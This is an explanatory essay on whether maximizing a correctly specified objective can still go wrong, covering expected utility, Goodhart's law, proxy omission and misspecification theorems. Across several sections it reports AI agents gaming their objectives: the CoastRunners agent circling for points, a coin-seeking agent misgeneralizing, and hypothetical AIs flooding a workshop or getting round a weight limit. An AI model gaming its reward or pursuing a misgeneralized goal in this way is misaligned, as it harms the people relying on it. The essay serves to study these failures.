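# Can optimizing a perfectly specified objective still be undesirable?

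## What "perfectly specified" can mean

To optimize is to search a set of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Engineers optimize the weight of a bridge, firms optimize profit, and developers train AI systems by adjusting them until they score well on a numerical measure. Such searches are known for going wrong. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, but it was not what he wanted. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, pairs the legend with a real case in which an AI agent that had learned to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, went in circles and never finished the race.

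In both stories, the trouble starts with a badly chosen measure. Strong optimization of the right measure might be harmless, or maximizing any measure, even a correct one, might be hazardous. Much of the disagreement depends on what people take "right" to cover, so a few terms need defining first.

An objective is the function that a decision maker or a system uses to score outcomes. The true value function scores outcomes as the people concerned really value them, though there may be no such function. Gabriel distinguishes AI that aligns with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and these differ whenever somebody asks for something that is bad for them. Maier, Maier and David (2025) add in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that even a single person rarely has one coherent utility function, since people in experiments systematically break the consistency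 conditions that such a function requires. A proxy is an objective that stands in for the true value function but differs from it for some outcomes, as points in CoastRunners stand in for racing well.

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score. Most real processes do this less consistently, and optimization pressure is the term for how strongly a selection process concentrates on the highest-scoring options. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents this pressure with a parameter, λ. The agent chooses a probability distribution over policies (complete plans of action) to maximize λ times the expected proxy score, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless default distribution. When λ is near zero, the agent stays close to the default, and as λ grows, it puts more probability on the policies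 with the best proxy scores. Maier and colleagues instead keep only the top fraction α of candidates by proxy score, so pressure increases as α shrinks towards zero.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the mechanism as optimization amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. On that description, optimization has nothing to amplify when the difference is zero, but we still need to specify in what respect the two must be the same.

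### Expected utility

Options seldom lead to one certain outcome, so an agent needs a way to score uncertain ones. The standard way is expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

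The numbers in $U$ do more than rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so she should leave it. Her ranking of the outcomes is therefore not enough to determine what she should do.

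John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where the distances between utilities can come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains their idea with holidays. Suppose that someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to sit at 0.75. The theorem generalizes this. It concerns a finite set of outcomes, all the lotteries over them, and four conditions on a person's preferences:

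- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

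Her preferences meet all four if and only if she always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has since written out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

The theorem shows less than people often think. It puts no limit on what a person values, so someone who prefers ruin can satisfy all four conditions. It doesn't provide a procedure for making decisions, since rational agents "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility, as the encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* puts it. It takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it has no bearing on whether anyone's beliefs are true. It gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's, which is a problem when "the people concerned" are many. It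 also doesn't show that everyone ought to meet the conditions, which is why there are rival theories designed to handle unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion, the problems listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

Because the utilities come from the person's choices among lotteries, they already reflect the person's attitude to risk. A critic who thinks maximizing expected utility is reckless must therefore believe that either the utilities or one of the four conditions is wrong.

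### Five parts of a decision

A decision of this kind has five parts: a ranking of outcomes, an attitude to risk, beliefs about what actions cause, a search over options, and a system that carries out the choice. The utility function specifies at most the ranking and the attitude to risk. $P_A$ represents the beliefs, the instruction to maximize represents the search, and nothing in the formula represents the system that carries out the choice.

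In an invented example, a river town has to choose among three flood plans. It can restore a wetland upstream, build a wall, or repair the old bank. The table gives the true utilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true probabilities.

| Plan | How it turns out | True utility | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | takes hold fully | 70 | 0.9 | 68 |
| | takes hold in part | 50 | 0.1 | |
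| Wall | holds | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| | breaks | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Repairs | bank lasts, cellars stay damp | 55 | 1 | 55 |

The council ought to restore the wetland. In each case, one part of the decision goes wrong and everything else is as it should be. The middle columns show the council's own estimates of each plan's value.

| Faulty part | Wetland | Wall | Repairs | Plan the town gets | Its true expected utility |
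|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 60 | 55 | Wetland | 68 |
| Ranking: the repaired bank gets 75, not 55 | 68 | 60 | 75 | Repairs | 55 |
| Attitude to risk: the broken wall gets 40, not 0 | 68 | 76 | 55 | Wall | 60 |
| Beliefs: the wall holds with probability 0.8, not 0.6 | 68 | 80 | 55 | Wall | 60 |
| Search: nobody thinks of the wetland | – | 60 | 55 | Wall | 60 |
| Carrying out: the works department misreads the order | 68 | 60 | 55 | Repairs | 55 |

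In the Midas case, the ranking is faulty. The council has forgotten about damp cellars, so it ranks a patched bank above a thriving wetland.

With the faulty attitude to risk, the five outcomes are still ranked correctly, with a broken wall as the worst. The council has only misjudged how much worse a broken wall is than the other outcomes, but that is enough to make a 0.4 chance of one look acceptable. If the council had checked its objective beforehand by asking residents to compare one certain future with another, it would have found no fault.

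Beliefs are separate from values of either sort. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory 5* also distinguishes how to rank prospects from which prospect goes with which action. In the flood case, the council scores every outcome correctly but trusts the wall too much. Even without a biased engineer, honest but noisy estimates have a similar effect, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated by chance (the optimizer's curse).

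When the search fails, the council has true values and true beliefs and picks the best plan on its list, but the list is too short to include a better one. This harm comes from too little optimization, so it would be odd to count it against optimizing. Search failures are routine in machine learning. Maier and colleagues divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible model into three errors. Approximation error arises because the model's architecture cannot express the best solution, and optimization error arises because the training algorithm stops short of the best solution the architecture can express. Both are failures of search. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite and often biased sample of the world, which makes it closer to a failure of belief. Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors persist however well the developers specify the objective.

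Outsiders to AI tend to overlook the fifth part. A works department that has only ever repaired banks may take an order for a wetland as an order for more repairs. The AI counterpart is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that happened to produce good performance in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples in deep learning systems. In an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent playing a video game received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which was exactly what its developers wanted. But in training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level went together. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which was the wrong goal once reaching the end no longer meant getting the coin. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement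 Learning* (2021), this tends to happen when several possible reward functions are indistinguishable from the intended one and lead to similar behaviour on the training set but not outside it.

Whether the coin case counts as misspecification depends on whose objective is meant. The developers wrote down the right objective, but the agent in effect pursues a wrong one. The objective that drives the agent's choices is the one that matters for judging harm, so misspecification here means any difference between that objective and the true value function. By this definition, the coin-seeking agent has a misspecified objective even though its developers specified the right one. Maier and colleagues lean toward the same view when they treat estimation error as a second source of misspecification.

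### Three readings of "perfect"

Someone who calls an objective perfect may mean only that it gives the correct values to outcomes that are certain. An objective that counts lives saved might pass this test, since everyone agrees that saving more lives is better. But it doesn't settle whether saving a hundred people for certain is better than an even chance of saving 201. The council that misjudged the broken wall had an objective of this kind, at least in how it ranked outcomes.

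A more demanding reading is that the objective gives correct utilities over gambles, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Then, if the true values meet the four conditions, expected utility is the correct score for every plan whose probabilities are known. Such an objective may still miss how an outcome comes about. Marklund and colleagues call a reward function consequentialist when it depends only on the outcome, not on how the outcome was generated. Suppose the fields for the wetland belong to a family that will not sell, and the council can get them only with a forged deed. An objective that scores only rivers and houses still gives the wetland 68. If the forgery is as bad as a loss of 15 points, whatever happens afterwards, the wetland's true value is 53, and the town should build the wall.

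On the broadest reading, a perfect objective assigns correct values to everything, including how outcomes come about. The formalism allows this because an outcome can be described finely enough to include its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, using the example of lying, that the character of an act can be a property of all its outcomes. In the same way, "a wetland obtained by forgery" is a different outcome from "a wetland obtained by purchase". Marklund and colleagues, in an example about a coding agent, treat an outcome as a whole trajectory of future observations, including logs and test results.

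The widest reading has two difficulties, one of which is absolute prohibitions. If killing an innocent person is wrong whatever else is at stake, no finite loss of utility can represent the prohibition. The natural repair is to rank every option first by whether it involves such a killing, but this breaks the continuity condition. It also has strange implications under risk, because very many acts carry some small chance of killing someone. So some moral views may have no true value function of the required kind.

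The other difficulty is that this reading can become trivial. If a defender may add any complaint about an optimum to the description of the outcomes after the fact, then optimizing a perfect objective can never be bad, and the claim has no bearing on objectives anyone might actually write down. Decision theorists know this worry well, since redescribing outcomes enough can make almost any preferences consistent with expected utility. The reading is still useful as a limiting case because it shows which assumptions must hold for an optimum to be beyond criticism.

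### Why nothing beats the optimum on the widest reading

There are four assumptions:

1. The objective gives every complete course of events its true value, and the true worth of a gamble is its expected utility.
2. The agent's probabilities are correct.
3. The agent can compare all its options at no cost, and one of them has the highest expected utility.
4. The agent does what it has chosen to do.

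No way of deciding can do better than choosing A*, the option with the highest expected utility, though some may tie with it. Any other rule, such as settling for the first acceptable plan, preferring whatever looks sturdy, or drawing lots, ends in either a single option from the same set or a lottery over several of them. By definition, no single option has a higher expected utility than A*. A lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of its options' expected utilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the town drew lots evenly among its three plans, its expected utility would be (68 + 60 + 55) / 3 = 61, compared with 68 for the wetland. By the first assumption, a rule that does worse on the objective is in fact worse.

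The argument does not guarantee a good result. One time in ten the wetland takes hold only in part, and a wall would probably have held and been worth 100. The argument also does not favour bold action. If it is worth something to consult the residents first, or to keep money back for a second attempt, a correct objective includes that value and the maximizer acts accordingly. The third assumption is stronger than it looks. With infinitely many options, each may be worse than some other, so there may be no best one, and Marklund and colleagues have to assume that a maximizing policy exists. Comparing every option freely also requires unlimited computation, which no real agent has.

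Anyone who thinks that optimizing a perfectly specified objective can still be undesirable must therefore deny one of the four assumptions or be using a narrower reading of "perfect". This gives some support to the misspecification view, which holds that optimization is harmful only because of misspecification, but less than it may seem. The council that trusted the wall too much had a correctly specified objective on all three readings, yet it chose the wrong plan for the town because it got one probability wrong.

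## The argument that misspecification is the whole problem

The misspecification view rests on a short argument:

1. More optimization pressure shifts the choice towards options that score higher on the objective, and it has no other effect.
2. If the objective matches the true value function, an option that scores higher is a better option.
3. So if the objective matches the true value function, more pressure never makes the expected result worse.
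4. Therefore, whenever more pressure does make the expected result worse, the objective differs somewhere from the true value function.

Suppose ten candidates have true values of 1 through 10. A selection process keeps the highest-scoring candidates and picks one of them at random. One objective scores every candidate at its true value. Another does the same, except that it gives the worst candidate a score of 11.

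| Candidates kept | Average true value with the exact objective | Average true value with one error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Top five | 8 | 7 |
| Top two | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Top one | 10 | 1 |

Tighter selection on the exact objective can only raise the average. Mild selection on the flawed objective also helps, but strong selection picks the worst candidate, even though nine of the ten scores are right.

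The argument traces harm to misspecification, but it is compatible with some misspecification being harmless. *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that are often conflated. The first is that maximizing a proxy U raises the true value V by less than maximizing V would, which is a tautology. The second is that maximizing U hard enough eventually lowers V, which is false for many pairs of functions. One example is V′ = 2U − V. If U and V both start at 10 in ordinary conditions, and hard optimization raises U to 100 while V falls to −50, then V′ rises from 10 to 250. Someone whose true values were V′ would be very happy with the same proxy. This example is contrived, because V′ is defined in terms of U. A more natural one is a person who wants the highest average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy. Knowing that a proxy is inexact is therefore not enough to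 expect disaster, and we also need to know more about human values.

Premise 1 is the weak point. It assumes that the process selects options by their true scores, but real agents select by estimates, as the council did when it overrated its flood wall.

### Extremes and surprises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has described two ways that maximizing an objective can turn out badly, and both can sound like objections to maximizing itself. The first is edge instantiation, in which the highest-scoring option lies at a weird extreme. *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces, because making each smile as small as possible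 produces the most smiles from a limited amount of matter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the more general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

Patches tend to fail for the same reason. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI ordered to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because more water scores higher. If its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If they award a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, it still floods the workshop, because that raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%.

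In each case, the objective leaves out something people care about. If the objective also subtracted even 0.01 for a flooded workshop, flooding would score 0.9899, and the AI would do better by adding four buckets and stopping, which scores 0.999. Arbital states that if values were simple enough for people to write down in full, the most extreme strategy would be what they really wanted, because the score would include every downside. An extreme result can be good, such as zero deaths from malaria. The argument assumes that people's values determine how good or bad very strange outcomes are, which is open to doubt.

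An unforeseen maximum comes from a wider search. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who judges outcomes by V and gives an AI the objective U. The programmer thinks through some policies, finds that π₁ has the highest expected U, and sees that π₁ is also good by V. The AI searches a larger set, which includes a policy π₀ that never occurred to the programmer:

$$E[U \mid \pi_0] > E[U \mid \pi_1] \quad \text{but} \quad E[V \mid \pi_0] \ll E[V \mid \pi_1]$$

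In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data, and he expected this to lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would achieve larger gains with a device that encrypted long runs of ones and zeros and then revealed the key, because the data would look random at first and then compress to almost nothing.

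If we replace U with V, the two inequalities contradict each other. An exact objective can still have an unforeseen maximum, but that maximum is then an improvement on π₁.

Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have warned that this aim is dangerous if people take it too far. Someone who maximizes one thing sacrifices everything else to it, and nobody can define or measure "the good" well enough to be confident that nothing important is missing. Some effective altruists think a future with more people is better, and others think nearly the opposite. Many favour utilitarianism, which gives no clear answer about whether to keep an inconvenient promise. If even a fifth of them decided deception was acceptable, trust would suffer throughout the community. The warning applies only to people who cannot be sure they are maximizing the right thing, and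 to that extent it agrees with the misspecification view.

The part of the warning about deceit and mistrust fits less well. Both would be bad on most accounts of the good, so an agent that maximized the good competently would avoid them. But a movement that spreads the goal of maximizing might cause them, because people can pursue a goal badly. The harm would then come from promoting the goal, even if the goal were correct.

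### A robot with two possible objectives

Some effective altruists reply that confusion about the good is a safeguard, because people who don't know what to maximize will hedge. Whether they should hedge depends on which objectives they are torn between. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. Its reward function is either $U_L$, which gives it 1 for every turn on the left square, or $U_R$, which gives it 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to $U_L$ and 49.9% to $U_R$, and it has no way to learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

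Staying on the left earns more in expectation than moving back and forth, even though it looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law because a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes $U_R$ irrelevant. Over 100 turns, ignoring the trip there, staying on the left earns an expected 50.1. Moving back and forth earns about 25, because the robot spends half its time on the square in between.

Suppose someone cares only about $U_R$ and has to choose the robot's policy before anyone knows the probabilities. $U_R$ is equally likely to be the more probable or the less probable function. If the robot commits to the more probable function, she has an even chance of 100 turns on the right square, so she expects 50. If it moves back and forth, she gets 25. She should prefer that the robot commit, and so should someone who cares only about $U_L$. She would object only after learning that $U_R$ was the less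 probable function.

*When Goodharting is optimal* concludes that a one-sided result isn't bad in itself. When people fear one, they know something about their values that the model leaves out. Armstrong gives four conditions under which they need not be unduly afraid:

- The agent maximizes a Bayesian mixture, which is the sum of all the candidate functions weighted by their probabilities. Maximizing only the likeliest function can be much worse. Suppose the robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 per turn under $U_L$ and 0.5 under $U_R$. The mixture gives this square 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.60, which beats 0.501 for the left square. A robot that maximized $U_L$ alone would stay on the left and earn nothing under $U_R$.
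- The ideal function is among the candidates, and its probability is not unfairly low. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to ensure. Simple proxies leave out key features of what people want, so any learning method that favours simple functions will favour the proxies.
- The functions are on a common scale. Otherwise a function with a probability of 1% and scores up to 100 has as much influence as a certain one with scores up to 1.
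- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the candidates include them. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1), or about 0.30 after ten turns and 0.18 after a hundred. A robot that slightly discounts future rewards will then keep returning to both squares, whatever probabilities above zero it gives the two functions.

Armstrong thinks diminishing returns explain part of the fear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. Conflict between the candidate objectives makes the problem worse. If a square is worth 1.5 under $U_L$ and −0.1 under $U_R$, its mixture score is 0.70, so the robot goes there even though doing so is harmful under $U_R$.

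Apart from the use of a mixture, these conditions concern whether the agent's model contains the right function in the right form, which fits the misspecification view. But they also stretch the idea of a perfect specification. If $U_R$ is correct, the robot stays on the wrong square forever, even though it weighed its evidence properly. Its objective is misspecified, since the mixture is not $U_R$, but nobody made a mistake they could have corrected. The case also depends heavily on the robot's inability to learn more. If it could ask its makers which square they meant, it could nearly double its expected reward.

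### Goodhart's law with an exact objective

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, one of which might apply even when the objective is exact. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal G and its proxy M to collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus random noise, states with a very high M tend to have both a high G and large positive noise. When G and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, for instance, a state with an M of 4 has an expected G of only 2.

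Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes M into a range where its old relationship to G no longer holds. This can happen because a simple model fitted only ordinary conditions, or because the world works differently beyond some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between M and G. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure of learning without anyone learning more.

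Adversarial Goodhart needs other agents with goals of their own. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

None of the four variants can happen when M and G are the same function, because no noise separates them, no threshold changes their relationship, and nobody can raise one without raising the other. But each variant has a closely similar failure that involves the agent's beliefs. An agent with an exact objective is still subject to the optimizer's curse when it estimates how well each plan would do. A wind-farm company that values electricity correctly may trust a faulty instrument in a gale, or forget that its own turbines will change the wind. Officials who want exactly the right thing, fewer live cobras, may not foresee that a reward will lead people to breed them.

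These are all failures of premise 1. The misspecification view is therefore correct about Goodhart's law in the strict sense but too strong as a claim about optimization in general. Its defenders could count correct beliefs as part of the specification, but then a perfect specification would require perfect knowledge of every action's effects.

### Could anything count against the view?

The view becomes trivial if a defender may answer every complaint, including one about rights or consent, by adding it to the objective. Moral philosophers debate the same move, which they call "consequentializing". Standard consequentialism is the theory that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, turns a rival theory into a consequentialist one by taking whatever is relevant to right action under the rival theory and making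 it relevant to the ranking of outcomes. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible rival.

Fitting an objection into a ranking of outcomes can take some ingenuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the example of Abe, who by common opinion should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Simply counting broken promises as bad outcomes implies that he should, since two are worse than one. Consequentializers therefore let the ranking depend on the agent, so that Abe ranks his own broken promise below two broken by others. The encyclopedia also points out that a rival theory can absorb consequentialism in the same way. A follower of Kant can absorb utilitarianism by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. So a theory's ability to absorb an objection is not evidence for the theory.

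The best reply is that the trick has limits. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds picks out the right options in every choice. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: the same options are right whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
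- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

Some familiar moral views violate the requirements that morality be agent-neutral and never create dilemmas. If people have rights that nobody may violate even to prevent more violations by others, then you and I should sometimes choose differently between the same two worlds, which violates agent neutrality. Absolute prohibitions create dilemmas when an agent cannot obey them all.

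Brown's example of a theory that breaks dominance permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, it permits the 100 and the 120 but forbids the 80. If a 60 replaces the 120, it permits both the 100 and the 80, so no single ranking can produce the verdicts in both cases.

The misspecification view could therefore be false. If an option's acceptability depends on what else was on offer, no ranking of these outcomes is correct, and maximizing according to any ranking will sometimes go wrong. Brown compares "the good" to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released. The statement that the thing which ought to be maximized ought to be maximized is false if there is no such thing, even though it sounds trivial. For a single AI system, agent neutrality matters less than the other two conditions, since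 its developers can write an objective that ranks worlds from that system's own standpoint.

A defender of the argument can still avoid refutation by describing outcomes more finely, so that "80 when 120 was available" becomes a separate outcome. The remedy is to require that any change to the objective apply to every case. If the town takes 15 points off the wetland plan because it needs a forged deed, it must take 15 points off every other plan that needs a comparable forgery. Without this rule, the defender could rewrite the objective after each bad result and never be shown to be wrong.

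### Does the view give any guidance?

The view might be true and still be useless, because nobody can know that a specification is perfect. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why it wouldn't solve the problem to build an AI that treats its objective as an estimate of human values and improves the estimate as it learns. Let V be people's true values, T the formal target that developers define in the hope that it means V, and U the AI's current estimate of T. Learning brings U closer to T, but it doesn't close a gap between T and V.

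Suppose the developers define T in terms of what human brains want. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats human protests as evidence about T and holds back. Later it scans a brain in detail and discovers that T, as defined, is highest when people receive heroin. It is now certain about T, so it learns nothing from protests and no longer has a reason to hold back. Making the AI permanently uncertain would not help, because if it can't learn about T from any evidence, it can't learn about T from protests either. An AI cautious enough to allow for every possible error might never act.

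A defender can answer that the view is meant to diagnose what goes wrong, not to serve as a procedure for making decisions. Brown similarly argues that a consequentialist standard of right action need not be a method for choosing actions, just as trying to fall asleep is a poor way to fall asleep. The diagnosis also offers some guidance, because it ties how hard one should optimize to how likely the objective is to be wrong.

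For example, suppose the objective for the ten candidates has the error described earlier with probability p and is otherwise exact. We don't know which score might be wrong, so we can choose only how many of the top candidates to draw from at random. The expected value is 10 − 9p for the top candidate, 9.5 − 4p for a draw from the top two, and 8 − p for a draw from the top five. Taking the top candidate is best if p is below 10%, drawing from the top two is best between 10% and 50%, and drawing from the top five is best above 50%. Quantilizers rely on a similar idea.

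On this account, the only reason to hold back is doubt about the objective, so without that doubt there is no reason to hold back. But p is hard to estimate, and the severity of the error matters as much as its probability. If the wrongly scored candidate is worth −1,000 instead of 1, taking the top candidate is best only when p is below about one in a thousand.

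## How small errors in an objective become large losses

Designers rarely expect to write down an exact objective. They hope that a nearly exact one will do nearly as well, but whether it does depends on how they measure closeness.

### A small error everywhere

Let V(π) be the true expected value of a policy π, and S(π) its expected score under the objective. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any policy the agent might choose. If π_S has the highest score and π_V the highest true value, then

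$$V(\pi_V) \le S(\pi_V) + \varepsilon \le S(\pi_S) + \varepsilon \le V(\pi_S) + 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps hold because the score and the true value differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π_S. So maximizing the objective loses at most 2ε compared with maximizing the true value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives this proof for any finite set of policies.

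The loss can be as large as 2ε because the best policy may score ε too low and another policy ε too high. In the river town, the wetland is truly worth 68, the wall 60 and the repairs 55. If the council's score for each plan is off by at most 3, the wetland scores at least 65 and the wall at most 63, so the town still gets the wetland. If the scores can be off by as much as 5, the wetland may score 63 and the wall 65. The town then builds the wall and loses 8, which is within the bound of 2 × 5 = 10.

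The bound assumes that S and V are on a common scale, since doubling every score makes the numerical difference large without changing any choice. It also limits only the loss that V measures. If V leaves out something critical, such as the consent of the family that owns the wetland fields, a small ε does not protect it.

A small average error does not guarantee a small loss. In the example with ten candidates, one of them wrongly scored, the average error is 1 point, but a maximizer loses 9 points. If we add correctly scored candidates, none worth more than 10, until there are a million in total, the average error falls to 0.00001 points, but the maximizer still picks the bad candidate and loses 9 points.

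Testing has the same weakness. If three million randomly chosen options all pass a test, the testers can be about 95% confident that the objective misvalues fewer than one option in a million. In a set of a trillion options, nearly a million could still be misvalued. The agent also searches for high scores rather than choosing at random, and options that the objective badly overrates are likely to have high scores. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an error that appears small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches.

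### Leaving out something people value

A common error in an objective is omitting part of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this error in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They accept that better optimization produces more value when the objective is complete, and examine what happens when it isn't.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Each attribute has a minimum value. Raising any attribute increases the state's true value but also uses more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. An AI agent receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

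If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, and get a higher score. An agent that averages over several candidate objectives, as Armstrong's robot does, has the same problem if all the candidates omit the same attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content, where true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can total at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. Shifting resources towards the first two attributes helps at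 first, and the total can reach its maximum of 20 when all four are 5. But the proxy keeps rising after that point until it peaks at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is only 14.1.

That loss is moderate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a necessary and sufficient condition for losses of any size. The condition is that, for every level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or bad. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

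In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose that people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so that true value is x + y. Both have a floor of 0, and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. True value then falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it is (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the proxy does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if floors are low, and here the floor on beauty limits the damage.

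The condition is too strong because it excludes every true value function that has a lower bound. Every state is worth at least that bound, so the condition requires the set of all states that resources allow to be compact. That set isn't compact, because the condition ignores the floors and attributes can therefore fall without limit. Yet a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, if x + y is compressed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, the resulting function fails the compactness condition, but optimizing the proxy still sacrifices all the beauty.

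Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, the proxy never leads to the best state, and under Actual Balance, it eventually makes things worse than they are now. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), so it separates the two cases correctly. But it assumes most of what needs proving, because once we know that the omitted attributes end up at their floors, we need only one more step to conclude that the result is worse than today. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the world satisfies Actual Balance. Neth finds this plausible and gives the example of an academic department that maximizes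 its number of publications, where no quantity of papers makes up for their having no significance at all.

Leaving something out of the objective can also cause no loss. If true value is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy counts only y, then true value and the proxy are both highest at x = 0 and y = 5. Even a proxy that loses some value may be worth using. In the example of happiness and beauty, the best possible state is worth 6.64, and maximizing the proxy gives 2.39 less. If finding and maximizing the true value function would use up more than 2.39 on the same scale, people should use the proxy.

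Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant. A suitably chosen proxy then has no error on the states the agent can reach, so every gain in score is a gain in true value. The other is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Neth objects that people would have to measure true value and the omitted attributes, which they used a proxy to avoid because measuring them is difficult. Neth suggests stopping optimization when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. People would then only need to judge whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard if the damage takes years to appear.

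### One misvalued state

An objective can also take everything into account and still misjudge a particular state. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how many such mistakes it takes to cause a catastrophe. Their definition of an optimizer covers many kinds of agent. An optimizer takes an objective, a starting probability distribution over states of the world, and a level of optimization pressure k, and it returns a new distribution. It has to meet four conditions:

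- When k is zero, the distribution does not change.
- Raising k never lowers the expected score.
- As k grows without limit, the probability of a score above any given level short of the maximum approaches 1.
- As k grows without limit, the expected score approaches the maximum.

The last two are equivalent when scores are bounded, as they are in all the paper's results. An objective is catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting distribution, drives expected true value to its lowest possible level as k grows.

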